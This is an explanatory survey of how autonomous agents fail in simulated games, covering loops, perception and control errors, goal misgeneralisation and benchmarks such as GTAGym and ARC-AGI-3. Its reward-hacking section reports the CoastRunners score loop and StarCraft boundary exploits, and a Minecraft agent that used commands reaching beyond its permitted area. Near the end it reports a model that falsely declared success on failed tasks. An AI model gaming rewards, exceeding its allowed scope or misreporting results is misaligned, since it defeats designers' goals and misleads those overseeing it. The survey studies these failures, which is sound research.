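# Failure Modes of Autonomous Agents in Simulated Environments

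## What counts as a failure of an agent in a simulated world?

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result. A simulated environment is a game or simulator whose state changes in response to those actions, such as a maze, a driving simulator or a Minecraft world. Researchers tested learning programs in games long before language models became popular. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to finish video games quickly, lists text adventures, Atari games, Go and StarCraft II among the earlier tests.

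A failure mode is a way of failing that an observer can recognise across many runs. Agents in simulated worlds fail in ways that recur from one game to the next. They get lost, repeat actions that do nothing, misread what is in front of them, and drift from their assigned goal. In teams, they obstruct their partners and sometimes fire on their own side. Many also die in ways that a cautious beginner would avoid.

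The best agents of late 2026 can nevertheless finish some very long games. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the run through that puzzle game cost $571 in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents defeated the game's final opponent in 27 hours and 14 minutes, though they died 605 times. *SpeedrunBench* cites a figure of 406.5 hours over two attempts for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to clear a Pokémon game. These are different games, so the times do not measure a speed-up, but the runs show that agents can finish a long game. Where and why agents still break down remains an open question.

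Task length alone does not seem to explain why agents fail. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 170 short tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Flappy Bird and 2048, and found that even the best agent performed far below humans. They tested older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but *EviCraft* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark from November, shows similar gaps. In a scene with fire-throwing monsters, GLM 5.3 Flash completed 2 of 30 runs in one set-up and 3 of 30 in another, and died in all the rest.

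### The loop, in a grid of nine squares

Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the cycle that all these agents share. The agent keeps an internal state, which summarizes what it has observed and done so far. It picks an action based on that state using a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and updates its state.

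A small grid with three columns (A, B, C) and three rows (1, 2, 3) is enough to show the parts. The agent starts at A1, in the bottom left corner, and the exit is at C3, in the top right. A wall fills the middle square, B2. At each step the agent observes the name of its own square and moves up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It receives −1 for each step that ends on an ordinary square and +5 for the step that reaches the exit, a scheme taken from a beginner's tutorial, *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026). Suppose the policy is "in column A go up until row 3, then go right".

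| Step (t) | Observation | Action | New square | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | up | A2 | −1 |
| 1 | A2 | up | A3 | −1 |
| 2 | A3 | right | B3 | −1 |
| 3 | B3 | right | C3 (exit) | +5 |

The whole run is one episode. C3 is a terminal state, which means the episode ends when the agent reaches it. Most test environments also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. In *Mastering PokeGym* (2026), for instance, each of 114 tasks in a recent Pokémon game starts from a prepared save file and ends when the agent succeeds or reaches its step limit, which is at most 360.

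A learning agent's training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the episode above has a return of 2. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 3.645, or about 0.94. Discounting favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent collects it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 is in effect planning for about two seconds. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Every first move from A1 in the grid is then worth −1, so going up is no better than walking into the outer wall.

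If we change one entry in the policy so that the agent goes right at A2, it hits the wall, stays at A2 and observes A2 again. The policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so the agent repeats this until the time limit. If the limit is 20 steps, the undiscounted return is −20. This is the simplest form of action loop, and much larger systems also get stuck in action loops. Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options and does not read the screen, finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* notes that it walked into one shut entrance 53 times along the way.

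The grid is easier than most games because the agent can tell exactly where it is from its observation. An agent in a maze may see only what lies ahead, and the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different action.

### Trained policies and language models in a harness

Reinforcement learning is one of two common ways to get a policy. The agent plays many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The reward is calculated with a formula that somebody wrote, and it is the main way the designer's goals shape the agent during training. If the formula leaves out something the designer wants, the algorithm does not adjust the policy to achieve it.

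A language model is already trained, mostly on text, before it plays a game, and it receives its goal as a written instruction. To play, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies observations, memory and tools, and carries out the model's actions. Ouyang and colleagues built a harness that takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, executes the single action the model returns and checks the resulting game state. The harness's prompt has fixed slots for the rules, controls, task and output format. It also includes the most recent rounds of play before each new observation, partly to help the model avoid repeating actions that have just failed.

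Other harnesses give far more help, or a different kind of control. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes the help an independent developer gave the model. The developer laid a grid over the screen, read the character's position from the game's memory, kept a text map of explored areas and had the system summarise its history about every 100 actions. The Minecraft agents of Faldor and colleagues played without seeing the screen. Each wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby, read the text that came back (position, health, inventory, any error) and wrote the next program.

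The policy of an agent of this kind is the model and the harness together, so it is hard to say that the model alone failed or succeeded. In one developer's first version, for example, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left the starting town. His later harness read the game's memory and gave Jev a list of legal options. A separate project finished the game, and its log of harness changes had 474 entries, most of which paired a failure with the change made in response. Another model, Claude Opus 5, monitored the game log and reworded the options when Jev got stuck. Tom's Hardware compares its role to a coach's, and it seems fair to credit a good part of the result to that coaching.

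### Four causes of a bad episode

It is more useful to define failure by what the designers or users wanted from the episode than by a low score. An agent can score well while doing something nobody wanted, or win despite repeated blunders. Benchmarks also differ on what ends a run. In *GameWorld*, an agent that loses all its lives restarts within the same step budget and keeps credit for its best progress, whereas a stricter test would record a death. A bad episode, by this standard, has four possible causes, which call for different repairs.

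The simplest explanation for a failure is that the agent lacks the skill. The grid policy with the wrong entry at A2 is one example. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes another in Pokémon Red, where agents tend to fall into action loops, open menus pointlessly and wander aimlessly. More training or a better harness may help.

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents avoided obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward formula was correct throughout. Going right and getting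 the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from lack of skill by counting two outcomes separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin but reaches the end of the level has learned the wrong goal. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from something pursuing a goal, averaged over possible reward functions. p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over such rules. A policy has misgeneralised its goal when its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). They computed both probabilities in a gridworld. For the video games, they based their argument on where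 the agents went, which leaves some room for other interpretations. For example, an agent might be heading for a tall wall rather than the right-hand side, though further experiments supported the right-hand side.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere.

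In other cases the agent maximizes the reward it was given, but that reward doesn't match what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, retells the best-known case. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

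The same thing happens in the grid if A2 holds a token worth +2 that reappears whenever the agent steps away. Shuttling between A1 and A2 for 20 steps earns 10, while walking straight to the exit earns 5. The token would do no harm if it didn't reappear, so the problem comes from the reward and the world together. Dharna and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the lagoon.

Designers often have little choice about using an imperfect score. In the dungeon game NetHack, agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train them on the game's own score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there. Written instructions can have similar gaps. Michael Andrzejewski's post *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* describes a language-model agent asked to maximise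 diamonds inside a marked area of Minecraft. He gave one building command as an example without forbidding others, and the agent used commands that reached outside the area and crashed the game.

The last cause is a faulty simulator. For example, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to surf on boxes because the physics let them push themselves along in mid-air. The distinction between a faulty simulator and a bad reward is partly a convention. In one case, StarCraft agents ran out of bounds so that the game's built-in AI would fight for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a faulty environment because the researchers fixed the boundary, but say they would have called it a reward problem if the fix had been a penalty.

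Watching an agent is often not enough to tell what causes its behavior. An agent that steps back and forth between A1 and A2 may have a broken policy, or it may be correctly maximizing a reward for collecting tokens.

### Why researchers look for failures in simulators

Simulated runs are cheap compared with hardware or human supervision. The Minecraft run cost about $520 at list prices, and one of the Jev developers put his costs at $1 to $1.70 a day.

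Failures in a simulated world are also repeatable. A researcher can restore the same save file, or fix the seed that generates the game's random events, and run the episode again with one thing changed. Andrzejewski did this with the diamond task. None of five attempts succeeded at first, and all five did after he added a second model that checked the agent's actions and restated the goal. Five attempts is a small sample, and the models date from the GPT-4 period, but this comparison would be hard to make in a hospital or a trading firm.

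Mistakes in a simulator mostly hurt nobody, so researchers can let an agent fail as often as they need. They can also edit the world. In CoinRun, a small change to the level generator moved the coin and exposed a wrong goal that researchers could not have detected in the original levels.

Modifying a game for testing can also hide failures. Ouyang and colleagues normally pause the game while the model thinks, so that the scores measure the quality of its decisions and not its speed. Without the pause, a character can fall off a platform during a two-second delay, so they built a second version of the benchmark that keeps running in order to study the effects of delay.

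## Why do agents get lost, stuck or crash?

To drive round a corner, an agent must see the bend, work out where its car is on the road, choose a route, decide how long to steer, and correct the steering if the car drifts. Current agents handle some of these stages much better than others. In games that pause while the agent thinks, the best agents can almost always walk through a city or a building, but they rarely manage to fly a plane and land it.

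### Walking, driving and flying in GTAGym

In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this range of skills with 150 tasks based on the crime game Grand Theft Auto V. They split 75 of its story missions into short stages and rebuilt 103 of these stages in their own 3D city. The other 47 tasks test aiming on still images from the game. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and replies with mouse movements and key presses, each press lasting up to one second. The 3D world pauses while the agent thinks. Checks on the simulator's internal variables determine whether the agent succeeded, and there is no partial credit.

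Six models attempted the tasks in two set-ups. In one, the agent had a written instruction and a history of at most ten screenshots. In the other, the goal appeared only in the first screenshot, and OpenAI's Codex harness kept a longer history, which it summarised as it grew. All six models did better with Codex, by 0.9 to 10.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 70.9%. Three experienced players who had already finished the original game averaged 89.8%.

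| Task (% completed, Codex harness) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Indoors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swimming and boats | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Following a target | 94.4 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Road driving | 71.7 | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Intercepting a vehicle | 41.0 | 15.4 | 82.1 |
| Evading pursuers | 25.0 | 18.8 | 81.3 |
| Flying | 8.3 | 0 | 45.8 |
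| Shooting | 73.6 | 79.2 | 88.9 |
| Sniping | 81.2 | 75.4 | 95.7 |

The other four models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B) scored between 33.1% and 41.8% overall, and none completed any flying or interception tasks.

Some of these categories are small. Each model tried the eight flying tasks three times, so Astra's 8.3% is two successes in 24 attempts. Flying is also hard for people, partly because each task includes taking off, passing any waypoints and landing so that the aircraft comes to rest in the right place. The largest gap between Astra and the human players is in evasion. The agent has three minutes to stay out of its pursuers' sight for 60 seconds in a row, and being seen even briefly restarts the count.

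Chen and colleagues also looked for the first error that mattered in each run. They examined 900 runs from the set-up without Codex, one per model and task, and could identify and classify such an error in 565 of them.

| First error | What it covers | Cases | Recovery within ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading objects, roads or map markers | 112 | 19.6% |
| Planning | Skipping a required step, or repeating a strategy that clearly isn't working | 96 | 30.2% |
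| Calibration | Pressing the wrong control, or pressing it for too long or too short a time | 157 | 36.3% |
| Regulation | Acting too early or late, or failing to brake or adjust as things change | 200 | 35.5% |

Calibration and regulation together make up 63.2% of the first errors. In most of these runs, the agent mishandled the controls before it made any serious mistake about the scene or the route. That percentage combines two strong models with four much weaker ones, so it describes the group better than it describes Astra.

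### Seeing the scene

Perception errors are less common in GTAGym than control errors, but agents recover from them least often. Even Astra, which recovered from 65.7% of its first errors overall, recovered from only 20% of those that were perception errors, though the figure for any one model is rough because the 112 cases are spread over six models. Recovery is probably rarer because the next screenshot is less likely to show the agent its mistake. An agent that steers too far will see the edge of the road, but one that has confused two map markers will see itself getting closer to the wrong marker, which looks like progress.

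Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialWorld*, made perception harder. They gave agents 760 tasks in eight simulators, most of them homes and city streets, and supplied only a first-person camera image, with no map, depth reading or coordinates. The best of 15 models, GPT-5, completed 17.4%. These models are older than the ones in GTAGym, so the low scores say little about the best agents of late 2026, but the failures are informative. Gao and colleagues read through 100 failed runs and found four kinds:

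- spatial disorientation, where the agent loses track of its position and cannot get back to a place
- object hallucination, where it tries to use something that is not in view
- premature termination, where it ends the task before reaching the goal
- action loops, which last until the agent's steps run out.

How often each kind of failure occurred was not reported, and one run can contain several kinds. In a simulated home, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed it was already holding a phone, went to fetch a computer mouse, hit a wall and kept trying to walk forward.

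Poor vision does not seem to be the main problem. Gao and colleagues found that sharper images made little difference. A wider field of view generally helped, up to a point, perhaps because the agent has to remember less about what is beside it. The models averaged 50.2% on tasks that only required operating objects, such as switching on a device, but 4.2% on tasks that also required moving around.

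*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out where in the world a scene is, also found that poor reasoning about navigation was the most common problem on every type of task. On its navigation challenge, 60.1% of failed episodes involved a navigation failure and 35.1% a vision failure. These shares may be imprecise because language models assigned most of the failure labels, using 160 human-labelled episodes as examples.

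Agents still make some navigation errors because they misinterpret what they see. *LookStep* (2026) describes a navigation model that usually sets off in the right direction but may turn at the wrong landmark when several similar objects are in view. It also sometimes stops outside the goal area, possibly because it misjudges distances.

### Knowing where you are

A harness can do some of this work for the agent by describing the scene in text, as the one in Gemini's Pokémon run did. But an agent that has its coordinates still has to use them to choose a move.

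Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found that a small language model was completely unable to aim using the positions and directions in its prompt. They tested a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in Cleanup, a game where seven agents must clean a dirty river before apples will grow nearby. An agent cleans by firing a beam in the direction it is facing. In one case, the prompt placed the agent at (14, 9), facing west, and listed the nearest dirt at (13, 5) and (15, 5), with the river to the north. The agent fired west, into sand, instead of turning north.

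In 5,250 decisions, the model fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and did nothing the other 4.2%. It never turned, although the prompt listed turning as a legal action, and it kept firing when there was no dirt in view. Mao and Perrault think the model picks the action whose name sounds most like the task. Reinforcement learning on the same list of actions raised the firing rate to 98.4%. The algorithm can only reinforce actions the agent tries, and this agent never tried turning.

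To fix the turning problem, Mao and Perrault replaced the single moves with a menu of options feasible at that moment, such as cleaning the dirt at a given square, and a path planner carried out the walking, turning and firing. The untrained model still collected no apples with this menu, but after training with it, the team averaged about 93 apples in a 150-step episode. The model is very small by 2026 standards, but the case shows that a spatial failure can persist even when the agent is given all the information it needs.

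*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested a different text format on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given whole levels from GVGAI, a framework for simple grid games, as tables with a word such as "wall", "floor" or "key" for each square. The levels ranged from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 squares. When the researchers moved the character to a random empty square and asked for its coordinates, the smallest model failed entirely and the larger ones were often wrong.

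Models that gave the wrong coordinates could still win. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that these models navigate by what is next to the character, without using an exact grid position. If so, the Cleanup model had the opposite problem, because it had exact positions but could not work out which way to face.

The agent therefore has to work out different things in each format. With pixels, it must infer both the layout and its own position. A text map gives the layout, but the agent has to locate itself on it. Coordinates give the position, but the agent has to calculate directions and notice obstacles. None of these experiments gave one model the same task in all three formats, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the format rather than the model or the game.

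### Planning several moves ahead

Jiwatode and colleagues also varied how many moves the model had to plan at once. Across all their models and settings, the agents won an average of 17.8% of games when they chose one move at a time, 26.2% when they planned five moves and 31.0% when they planned ten. The largest model's win rate rose from 33.3% with one move to 54.2% with ten. A longer plan makes the model check that a route leads somewhere before it sets off. An agent that chooses one move at a time can more easily end up undoing its previous move.

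Letting the models reason before answering raised the average win rate from 7.8% to 43.3%, but it also raised the time per move from about half a second to 86 seconds. The share of runs that reached a proper ending (a win, a loss or the game's own time limit) fell from 98.6% to 59.7%. Small models sometimes get caught in repetitive reasoning and fail to return a usable action. Explaining the game's causes and effects in the prompt helped much less, with average win rates of 25.0% with the explanation and 24.6% without it.

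Agents won about 40% of games on the easiest level and 12% on the hardest. In the game with coloured keys and doors, they often headed straight for the exit and ignored the keys, which were worth points.

Only the agent moves in these mazes, so a ten-move plan is as good on the tenth move as on the first. A plan for driving among other cars usually gets worse as those cars move.

### How long to hold a key

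After choosing a route, an agent has to decide how long to press each control. Chen and colleagues describe four ways this goes wrong.

**Mistimed steering.** The weaker models often noticed an upcoming turn on the map but steered too late or for too long. Kimi K3 approached one bend at 24.2 metres per second and held the accelerator and steering for one second. By the next screenshot, the car was travelling at 30.5 metres per second, had turned about 67 degrees and was at the edge of the road.

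**Late descent correction.** GPT-6.1 Sol brought a plane close to the runway, but at a height of 18.6 metres the plane was falling at 9.3 metres per second, about two seconds from the ground. The model spent one second reducing the throttle, which hardly changed the rate of descent, then pulled the nose up too briefly and crashed.

**Failure to keep blocking.** To intercept a car, the agent must hit it, brake, and stay in front of it until the target has been almost stationary for 1.5 seconds. In one run, Sol hit the target and slowed it to 0.2 metres per second, but Sol's own car was still moving at 37.5 metres per second. Sol accelerated for another 0.8 seconds and lost contact, and the target drove away.

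While escaping pursuers, Sol hit a building, then accelerated and steered into the wall for a full second before reversing.

In all four cases the agent had a sensible aim, but it either misjudged how far the vehicle would move before the next screenshot or kept using a control that had stopped working.

Shorter key presses help because the agent looks at the screen more often. Chen and colleagues tested this with Sol on the 103 3D tasks. Sol completed 62.1% of them with the usual limit of one second per press, 66.3% with a half-second limit, and 60.5% with a two-second limit. The gains from the half-second limit were largest in following and interception. Sol could choose short presses under every limit, but with the two-second limit about two-thirds of its actions lasted longer than one second, so it seems to choose poorly how long to act without looking. The half-second limit also nearly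 doubled the number of decisions per task and multiplied the input tokens by 2.6.

This result fits with the benefit of long plans in GVGAI. A plan is useful as long as the agent's picture of the world stays accurate. That may be the whole game in a static maze and well under a second in a car chase.

### When the game does not wait

All these GTAGym scores were measured with the simulation paused while the model computes its next action. When Chen and colleagues kept the simulation running, Sol's score on the 3D tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. Sol failed every following, interception and evasion task. Its success rate stayed at 100% in on-foot and indoor tasks and at 93.3% in climbing tasks, where little happens if the agent stands still.

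The timings explain this pattern. An average task in the running world took 448 seconds of game time and about 32 decisions, or roughly 14 seconds per decision. Sol pressed keys for less than one of those seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 210 metres in 14 seconds, and a task that involves following a target by car fails once the target is more than 200 metres away.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses the term "action age" for the time between an observation and the resulting action taking effect. An old action may be useless or even dangerous. In the shooting games of *ROAR* (2026), agents dodged after being hit and fired at places their targets had already left, and every model's average score was lower in real time than in turn-based play.

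More reasoning can make an agent play worse. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in the battle game League of Legends at two levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, it took 16.67 seconds per response and succeeded at 16.7% of tasks. At low effort, it took 7.47 seconds and succeeded at 25.0%, probably because it could respond to more of what was happening.

Slower agents can still win, though. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 lost more than any other model on a monster-shooting task when its thinking time counted against the game clock. Under the same rule, it still had the highest average win rate in two-player matches, although it needed about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals needed 4 to 7. Its better choices apparently made up for the delay.

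One possible remedy is to send the game several seconds of actions at once, so that the character keeps moving while the model prepares the next batch. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) tried this with Qwen3.8-27B on 31 of the browser-game tasks from *GameWorld*. The success rate rose from 7.26% to 11.29%, but average progress through the tasks rose only from 24.99% to 26.46%. The model chooses queued actions from an older view of the game, and a longer queue delays the next correction.

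### Noticing a mistake and recovering

Stronger agents recover from more of their mistakes. In GTAGym, Astra recovered within ten decisions after 65.7% of its first errors, Sol after 49.3%, and the other four models after between 21.6% and 25.6%. Chen and colleagues counted a recovery when the agent finished the task or made renewed progress on two consecutive steps. In one case, Astra steered left for 0.8 seconds and ran off the road, then returned to its lane with presses of less than 0.2 seconds.

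A longer memory can help an agent avoid repeating itself. With the Codex harness, Astra recalled that one approach to a motorcycle had been blocked and tried another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept track of the rooms it had searched and the doors that would not open. But memory summaries can also preserve a misreading or lose the goal.

An agent can't easily tell when it is stuck, because a single failed step is often harmless. *LG-VLN* (2026), a navigation system for simulated buildings, therefore looks for a lack of progress over several steps. The signs include forward moves that barely change the agent's position, repeated visits to the same area, switching between two similar waypoints, and constant turning. If these signs persist, the system suspends its current waypoint, looks around for better evidence and, if necessary, explores in another direction.

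Collisions can look harmless in some simulators because navigation tests commonly let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it (Pham, 2026, *Successful but Unsafe*). Pham compared sliding with a stricter rule, under which a collision stops the agent from moving forward, and added a simple guard against collisions to five agents. Under the stricter rule, the guard removed 62–98% of the steps with collisions and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding, it left success rates unchanged. An agent that often hits obstacles can therefore score well in a simulator that allows sliding and badly in one that doesn't.

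Other agents give up too soon. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.4 on 609 tasks. GPT-5 completed 78 and GPT-5.4 completed 40. In the environments with comparable records, GPT-5.4 falsely declared success in 32.4% of its failures and declared that it had failed in another 48.5%. GPT-5 mostly failed by running out of steps. In one task, GPT-5.4 tried once to switch on a laptop and stopped after two steps, while GPT-5 kept trying and succeeded after 18.

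### Which failures are old?

Many of these problems are older than language-model agents. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find objects such as chairs in scanned houses. They watched 300 episodes and labelled the 125 failures by hand. The agent got trapped against debris, circled through the same places, overlooked the object, got stuck close to it, or walked up to it and went past. Sometimes it explored steadily but never found the object.

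The agent circled even though its sensors gave its exact position relative to the start, so not knowing its coordinates doesn't explain the loops. Ye and colleagues found that its internal state held little information about how long it had been in one place, and they interpret the loops as a failure of memory.

The agent walked past the object because its training reward included a bonus for visiting new areas, so it could still earn reward by exploring after it had found the chair. Ye and colleagues trained a second version whose final policy was rewarded only for finding the object. That version rarely walked past the object, but it explored less, often quit early and failed in 151 of the 300 episodes.

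The models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2026 still looped and quit early. None of their four kinds of failure involves walking past the goal to collect an exploration bonus, as expected, since they did no training with such a bonus. Astra and Sol's perfect indoor scores suggest that aimless searching has faded, at least for the best models, although GTAGym has only eight indoor tasks and its scenes are very different from those in earlier tests. Agents also get stuck on obstacles for less time. Ye and colleagues counted an agent as trapped if it collided more than 50 times before reaching two new areas, whereas Sol wasted one second before reversing away from a wall, though even that delay is enough to matter in a chase.

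### What training can fix

Chen and colleagues tried to remove some of these failures by training Qwen3.8-27B on 50 new walking routes. They kept these routes apart from the test routes, though both were in the same city. The reward for each run was

R = S + 0.3(1 − S)P − 0.1·[N > 100]

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, P is the fraction of the original distance that the agent had covered by the end, and the last term deducts 0.1 if it needed more than 100 decisions. A failed run that ended halfway to the goal would earn 0.15. P depends only on the final position, so the agent cannot collect extra reward by walking back and forth.

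After training, the model's success rate on the walking tests rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. Before training, it often repeated the same useless action when something blocked its way. Afterwards, it more often detected that it had not moved and tried something else. This habit seems to have carried over to similar tasks. Success rose from 46.7% to 73.3% on climbing tasks and from 57.6% to 69.7% on swimming and boat tasks. On 100 tasks in the original Grand Theft Auto V, which also paused for the model, success rose from 15% to 23%.

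Vehicle control did not improve. The model still completed 3.3% of the road-driving tasks and none of the flying or interception tasks, and its shooting got slightly worse.

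## Why do agents misread a world or drift from their goal?

An agent can control a car or a character perfectly and still fail because it is wrong about the world or about what it is supposed to do. The nine-square grid can illustrate three ways this happens. An agent that thinks the wall at B2 is open has a wrong model of the world and will keep planning routes through the wall. An agent that found the exit at C3 in every training episode may have learned to go to C3 rather than to the exit, in which case it will still go to C3 after someone moves the exit. A third agent knows the map and starts with the correct goal, a written instruction to reach the exit, but after many steps up and down column A it loses that goal and keeps repeating those steps.

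One episode may not be enough to tell these failures apart, but they need different fixes. Repeating the instruction might help the agent in column A, but it would not help the agent that is wrong about where the wall is.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out what each button does and what counts as winning, then use what it learned on later levels.

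The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

(human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. At launch, the human in this formula was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard, so an agent can make some progress and still score very low. Even so, the scores in spring 2026 were very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

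ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines 160 runs by these two models to find out why. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

The most frequent failure was learning what an action does without learning what it is for. In one game, Opus knew by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another button dip the container in paint. To win, it had to reproduce a target picture by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Opus never put the two facts together and scored 0%.

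The models also confused new games with famous ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing ideas that only make sense in Breakout.

Some models won a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

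ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the staff used separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking.

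### How much of this was the harness?

The standard harness caused part of the confusion. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that OpenAI found while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

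When the researchers kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol produced about a sixth as much output because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at each turn. The researchers estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair, provided they are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark.

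This makes the May findings harder to interpret, because even a highly capable model has difficulty building one theory of a game and carrying it to the next level if it loses its reasoning after each move.

GPT-6 Astra showed the same dependence on memory in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The best score was 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. Reasoning effort mattered much less with the adapter. Across six effort levels, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

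Astra also learned quickly. At its highest effort setting with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Another near-perfect result came from an older model with better tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games using Strands Agents' own open-source harness. Opus's official score was 30.16%. The harness turns each board into text, saves it to a file and adds it to a log of the whole game. Opus could search the log, write and run its own scripts, and then submit a queue of actions. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

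The underlying method comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026). In one of the scripts described there, the agent wrote its theory of the game as code, replayed every action in the log, and checked whether the code predicted the boards that followed. The method works because an agent that does this will notice when it has won a level for the wrong reason. None of the agents in the May examples made such a check.

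| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, history summarised | Public | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 | Strands, with log and scripts | 25 games | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The Strands figure deserves some caution because the public demonstration set also has 25 games, which anyone can play in advance, whereas the official scores come from the semi-private set. The difference between 30.16% and 99.95% may therefore reflect easier or more familiar games as well as the harness. A harness that helps with familiar games does not always help with new ones. In a test at the launch, an earlier Opus model with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game its developers knew and 0% on one they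 didn't. The Strands tools are much more general than that harness, and Astra's result on the semi-private games makes it more plausible that good memory helps with new games.

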